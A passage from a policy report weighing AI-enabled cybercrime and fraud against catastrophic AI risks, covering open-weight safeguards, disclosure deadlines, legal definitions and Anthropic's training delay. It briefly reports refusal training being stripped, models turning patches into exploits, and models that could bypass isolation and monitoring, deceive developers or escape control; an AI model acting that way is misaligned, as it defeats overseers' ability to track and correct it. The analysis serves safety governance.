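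The 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard is hard to reconcile with curl's experience, but it covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without the same independent check. In October, Anthropic also launched a scanner that lets projects request a search and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the review work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

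Fewer, better reports might get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a project that also searches open-source software with AI, but checks each finding and sends reproducible evidence of it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The project is tiny and Cornelißen has a stake in it, but the approach seems right.

A published fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

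Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes the details. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a fix comes out, compared with the previous deadline of 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic aims to agree on a pace with any project before sending it large numbers of reports.

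A shorter deadline might hurry a large company that has been ignoring a report, but it does little to help a volunteer who has forty reports to handle. Publishing unfixed flaws would also give criminals a list of targets. When a maintainer is willing to fix a flaw but lacks the time, Anthropic should extend the deadline and pay someone to write and test the fix.

### What developers of open-weight models can do

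Developers of open-weight models have their best chance to prevent misuse before they publish the weights, because afterwards they can apply what they learn only to their next model. They can run the same cyber tests as other providers on a version retrained to remove its refusals, since some users will remove them anyway. If the model proves too dangerous, they can offer it only as a hosted service, or first host it for several months to see how people misuse it.

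Developers can also filter hacking material out of the training data. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* explains that this has limited effect because much of a model's hacking ability comes from its general skill at reasoning about code, and an agent can look up what its training left out.

Refusal training stops casual misuse, but users can easily undo it. Some developers don't seem to use it at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit.

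Finally, developers can monitor the copies they host themselves, for example with a probe like Reflection AI's. This covers many customers, because large models need expensive hardware that most people would rather rent than buy. It doesn't cover criminals who use another hosting company or their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year, so criminals who wait long enough won't need a host.

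These limits have to be weighed against the benefits of open-weight models. The AI Security Institute notes that organisations can run these models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. A hospital investigating a break-in has good reason to want all three.

### Restrict the models or spread them to defenders

Some security experts think it is already too late to restrict these abilities. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that open-weight models have closed the gap. Uren also reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe governments or companies can keep the technology from criminals.

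*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that AI agents can make small organisations with unusual software profitable targets. Criminals used to mostly ignore them because tailored attacks took so much skilled work. With an agent, criminals can try thousands of these attacks cheaply and still make a profit if nearly all of them fail. These organisations are also the least likely to join a programme like Glasswing, so a head start for Apple and Microsoft does little for them directly.

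The case for restriction is that even a few months' delay can be valuable. The later measurements still found a lag of four to seven months, which doesn't fit Uren's claim that the gap has closed. A general release would help criminals immediately, while defenders would still have to repair and update their systems. Wider access would also produce more reports for maintainers who can't handle the ones they have.

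The evidence supports keeping the ability to build working attacks behind trusted access for now, while giving small organisations more help to find and fix flaws in their own systems. When an open-weight model can build such attacks as well as the provider's model can, the provider should review the restriction, because by then it will mostly hinder defenders who follow the rules.

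## Divide effort between present crime and catastrophic risks

Criminals use today's models every day, mostly to take money. But labs wrote most of their safety frameworks for catastrophic risk, the risk of a single event that causes mass deaths or extreme economic damage. A provider draws on the same investigators, researchers and computing power for both problems, so work on one may leave less for the other.

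### What counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 has a fairly detailed definition. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

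- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law counts "theft by false pretense" as theft, so it can cover fraud, but only if the model runs the scam more or less alone and takes more than $1 billion in one incident. It also excludes harm from information that people could get in much the same form without an AI model.

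The condition about human oversight excludes a lot of crime from the definition, and the law doesn't define "meaningful" oversight. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report, people chose the targets and reviewed the results. If one of those groups had done $2 billion of damage, a lawyer could still argue that the crime fell outside the definition because a person was supervising the model.

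OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, counting harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, uses the law's lower thresholds. The $6 billion theft from Binance in October was well above the legal threshold but far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

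METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Ten of them list cyberattacks or cyber weapons among the threats they cover, and none lists fraud.

Fraud doesn't meet these definitions because it consists of many separate crimes. The complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 reported an average loss of about $40,000, so a single incident would have to combine about 25,000 of them to reach $1 billion. Even if all the fraud reported to the bureau that year, $17.7 billion, had been one event, it would have been less than a tenth of the $200 billion or more that OpenAI's definition requires.

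Automation could change this. The network of fake dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its users probably lost small sums, but if a network of that size took $40,000 from each person, the total would be $1 billion. SB 53 doesn't say whether thousands of thefts by one automated system count as a single incident. California should settle this before a case arises.

### How the two kinds of risk differ

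| | Present cybercrime and fraud | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The FBI alone received about 61 AI-related complaints a day in 2025 | Rare or unprecedented |
| Harm per event | Usually thousands to millions of dollars | At least 50 deaths or $1 billion, and far more by OpenAI's definition |
| Reversibility | The economy recovers, though many victims don't | Deaths are permanent, and some events may be impossible to stop |
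| Feedback from experience | Frequent, from bans, complaints and repeat attempts | Mostly from tests and near misses |
| Tolerance for a safeguard that sometimes fails | High, if it prevents enough crime | Low, because one failure may be too many |

Feedback matters most for how a provider works. If a new check on scam accounts doesn't work, investigators can find out within weeks and change it. Aviation and nuclear power also developed safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that companies can't learn this way when the first accident could be irreversible or global. OpenAI similarly says that experience with released models is a good guide to existing risks, but that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

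Near misses provide some feedback. As far as Anthropic can tell, nobody came to harm during the eleven months when its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms, but the company learned that it could lose a major safeguard without noticing.

Fraud prevention can tolerate more failures than the prevention of catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of attempts. If criminals attempt 1,000 scams worth $40,000 each, the safeguard reduces their takings from $40 million to $2 million, which is a great success. Now suppose that over several years, 20 people try to get help with a biological weapon. The same safeguard would have a 64% chance of letting at least one of them through. It would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring that chance down to 2%.

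This somewhat overstates the danger, because an attacker who gets past a filter would still need many good answers, as well as materials and laboratory skill, to make a weapon. But a provider can reasonably accept more false alarms in biology than in an ordinary fraud check.

### Why hacking is both

Taking over a retailer's cloud systems requires many of the same skills as attacking a power company. Whether a break-in becomes catastrophic depends mainly on the target, how many other organisations depend on it, and whether anyone can restore the systems quickly. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a possible source of catastrophic risk, alongside biological attacks and loss of control.

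The risk tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework span this range. Tier 1 covers help with known methods of attack, and its examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The extortion of 17 organisations in 2025 seems to fit there. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The tiers rank models by ability, so they are a poor guide to how much damage criminals are doing. A provider that concentrated on Tier 3 could neglect attacks that need only a Tier 1 model.

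Hacking ability can also weaken the safeguards against every other risk. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. The July break-in at Hugging Face made this warning much less hypothetical.

The case for spending on cyber safeguards therefore holds whichever kind of risk matters more. But a safeguard against one kind won't always reduce the other. Many extortionists get in with stolen passwords, so a safeguard that only stops a model from finding unknown flaws would barely affect them.

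### Which safeguards serve which aim

| Safeguard | Present crime | Catastrophic risk | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Yes | Yes | Computing power, users' patience |
| Account enforcement and threat intelligence | Yes | Yes | Investigators, some privacy |
| Incident response | Yes | Yes | On-call engineers |
| Protecting the model's files from theft | Partly | Yes | Security staff, researchers' convenience |
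| Reviewing persona apps and warning banks | Yes | Very little | Investigators |
| Biological-weapons filters | Very little | Yes | Computing power, biologists' patience |
| Research on models' own misconduct | Partly | Yes | Researchers, computing power |

The first three serve both aims because they don't depend much on what the user wants. Investigators can link accounts by their payment cards whether the owner is a romance scammer or someone asking about pathogens. OpenAI lists threat intelligence, classifiers, human review and investigations among the ways it checks whether its protections against systemic risks are sufficient. It used much the same methods to find the scams run from Cambodia.

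A shared system still needs specialists and separate settings. A probe trained on hacking won't detect a dangerous biology experiment, and an investigator who can trace stolen cryptocurrency may not understand text about biological viruses. But adding a second classifier costs much less when the logging, alerts and review tools already exist.

Work on present crime and work on catastrophic risks compete most directly for reviewers. Suppose a provider has 20 reviewers who can each check 48 alerts a day, or 960 in all. If its biological monitor sends them 600 alerts a day, they can check only 360 for hacking and fraud. A manager can't safely ignore the biological alerts, even though nearly all of them may be false. A better second-stage classifier could free more reviewers for fraud than moving staff between teams would.

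Users will also tolerate only a limited number of false refusals. Suppose customers start to leave once a provider wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. If the biological filter accounts for half of those refusals, only half remain for the hacking and fraud filters, even though honest requests in those areas are harder to tell from criminal ones. A provider should set a combined limit on false refusals, because each team could keep its own filter's rate reasonable while the total is still too high for customers.

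Computing power is easier to share because a probe uses so little of it. Large-scale red-teaming and research on models' misconduct need much more, but so does training the next model, so safety teams could take some from training rather than only from each other.

### An invented comparison

One way to compare the two kinds of risk is to multiply each loss by its probability. Suppose fraud costs $20 billion a year and one measure would cut that by 1%, while another measure would halve the chance of an event that does $1 trillion of damage.

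| Risk | Expected loss per year | Reduction | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud costing $20 billion | $20 billion | 1% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion event with a yearly chance of 0.1% | $1 billion | Half | $500 million |
| $1 trillion event with a yearly chance of 0.02% | $200 million | Half | $100 million |

Preventing the catastrophe saves as much as reducing fraud if the catastrophe has a 0.04% chance of happening each year, or once in 2,500 years on average. At 0.1%, preventing it saves more than twice as much as reducing fraud, and at 0.02% it saves half as much.

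Nobody can measure a probability this small for a new technology. The chance of ten years passing without such an event is 99.0% if the yearly probability is 0.1%, and 99.8% if it is 0.02%. Ten years without one would therefore give us almost no evidence about which estimate was right. Expert judgement and tests of models' abilities help, but estimates based on them could easily still differ by a factor of five.

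Companies have also said little about how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues checked 12 companies for a stated maximum, given as a probability and a severity, and all of them scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. If companies published even rough ranges, outsiders could see whether they disagreed about the probability of a disaster or about how much risk to tolerate.

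The other numbers in the example are uncertain too. A single provider probably can't halve a worldwide risk when other companies offer similar models, and scammers can also switch models. But a provider can at least test its effect on fraud. It could add a new check to a random half of its higher-risk applications, then compare the number of scams that investigators and outside complaints reveal in each half.

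Cost can also change the ranking. If the fraud measure costs $10 million, it saves $20 per dollar spent. If the catastrophe measure costs $100 million, it saves $5 per dollar, even at the higher probability. A provider with enough money should do both, but one with only $10 million should start with fraud.

### What expected cost leaves out

The calculation counts a $40,000 loss the same whether it falls on a bank or a pensioner, and it includes deaths only if someone puts a price on them. It also leaves out the forced labour in scam compounds, the privacy users give up for monitoring, and the work customers can't finish when they are wrongly refused.

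It also treats a guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year as equal to a 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 trillion. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can rely on averages like this, but a society can't be sure of recovering from a disaster. Many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the small chance of ruin than to avoid the guaranteed loss. If a disaster could end civilisation, the loss would also include everything future generations would have had.

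That argument can go too far, because anyone can make a remote risk take priority by imagining a worse disaster. If someone raised the damage in the last row from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, halving the risk would save $10 billion a year, 50 times as much as the fraud measure, even though the evidence hadn't changed. A provider should therefore require a plausible route from its model to the harm before it spends heavily on preventing that harm.

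Since the ranking is so fragile, a provider shouldn't base its whole budget on it. It makes more sense to first fund the safeguards that serve both aims, then guarantee each problem a minimum of specialist staff, and allocate the rest according to new evidence. For instance, a large jump in a model's biological ability should move staff toward catastrophic risks, and a new kind of automated scam should move them toward present crime.

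### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or phishing, but an email service can check the sender and the links. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few actors would concentrate power and leave everyone vulnerable if the controls failed.

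The evidence on fraud supports much of this, since banks can stop a payment no matter which model the scammer used. The argument is weaker for hacking by AI agents, where the provider may see every command and can stop an attack before the victim notices it.

Resilience can also help against catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, which makes biological weapons harder to build, and agreed procedures for responding to cyberattacks. They also warn that current efforts are uneven and largely untested. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain a runaway AI system, and that officials will be more willing to do so if hospitals and water companies can cope with a shutdown.

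The main disagreement is about speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls its differences with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about its limits no longer apply. If progress is gradual, society can learn from the first serious incidents and strengthen its defences, but it may not have time to do so if progress is very fast. Recent progress makes it unwise to rely on having decades to adapt, although models can advance quickly while hospitals and banks still take years to change how they work.

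### The case for putting catastrophe first

Supporters of this view accept that fraud does more measurable harm today, but they argue that a society can recover from fraud and may not recover from a catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". The reply argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

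In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also warned that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

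Sceptics suspect that warnings of catastrophic risk serve AI companies' interests. An opinion article in Undark, a science magazine, argues that talking about a hypothetical threat costs these companies far less than dealing with immediate harms. That may explain some of what executives say, but the risk could still be real. A better test of the warnings is whether the company issuing them gives up anything as a result, such as revenue or its competitive position.

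### Whether present crime is practice for something worse

A third view is that a provider doesn't have to choose, because dealing with ordinary criminals teaches it to handle more dangerous users. Extortionists and scammers attack its safeguards constantly, which gives investigators and on-call staff experience that exercises can't fully provide. A team that has never removed a network of fake accounts will probably do it badly the first time, and it would be better to make those mistakes on a crypto scam than on a catastrophic threat.

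Lifland (2026) makes a similar argument about slowing AI development in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland thinks this wait is useful partly as practice for longer ones.

Good results against fraud could make a provider too confident in its defenses against catastrophic risks. Most criminals want money and return often, so they leave payment trails and repeated patterns. Someone planning a biological attack may need help with only one project and never pay for an account, and a model that tries to deceive its developer leaves no payment trail.

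A provider could test how well its investigators' experience with crime carries over to catastrophic risks by staging both kinds of case. Red-teamers might run a mock extortion campaign and a mock weapons project through similar networks of accounts, without warning the investigators. If the investigators found the extortion campaign in a day but took a month to find the weapons project, their experience wouldn't be carrying over well.

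### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the US and UK to read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks (including bias, misinformation and job losses) or its benefits, or to read no headlines. Participants rated what AI might do and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious the effects would be.

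People who read about existential risks became more inclined to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no drop. Across all groups, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

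This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about present harms. But each participant read only five short items, so the experiments don't show what years of such coverage would do. They also didn't measure how companies or governments spend their money. Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, says public debate "shouldn't be ‘either-or’", and people can worry about both problems at once. But money and investigators' time spent on one problem can't be spent on the other.

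Providers could supply the missing evidence by publishing how many staff and how much computing power they devote to each kind of risk. If fraud investigations shrank whenever a company expanded its work on catastrophic risks, critics would have a strong case.

### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until January to address future risks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. The delay will last at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend it if needed. This delay is separate from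 the company's pause on general release.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can keep improving its methods before it trains the model.

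The 14-day waiting period could have a larger effect, because it would apply to each model that advances the frontier:

| Measure | Forecast | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Lifland, dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Lifland, AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | Lifland, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
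| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock, superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock, superintelligence | 126 days |

The last two estimates are from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that waiting slows progress only modestly because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates use versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both sets also depend on how much AI speeds up research, which is hard to predict.

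Critics think Anthropic should go much further. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate for what is coming. The claim about today's systems seems too generous, given how much extortionists have done with public models.

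The forecast measures only part of the delay's value. If Anthropic finishes its security work before training starts, the model's files will be better protected from the first day, rather than months after a thief may have copied them. That holds even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Better protection would also help against ordinary crime, because anyone with stolen files could run the model without monitoring or account bans. The delay does nothing about criminals who use models already on sale.

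Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic has given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic could answer this by publishing its original training schedule, how it used the spare computing power, and which security and alignment standards it met before starting in January.
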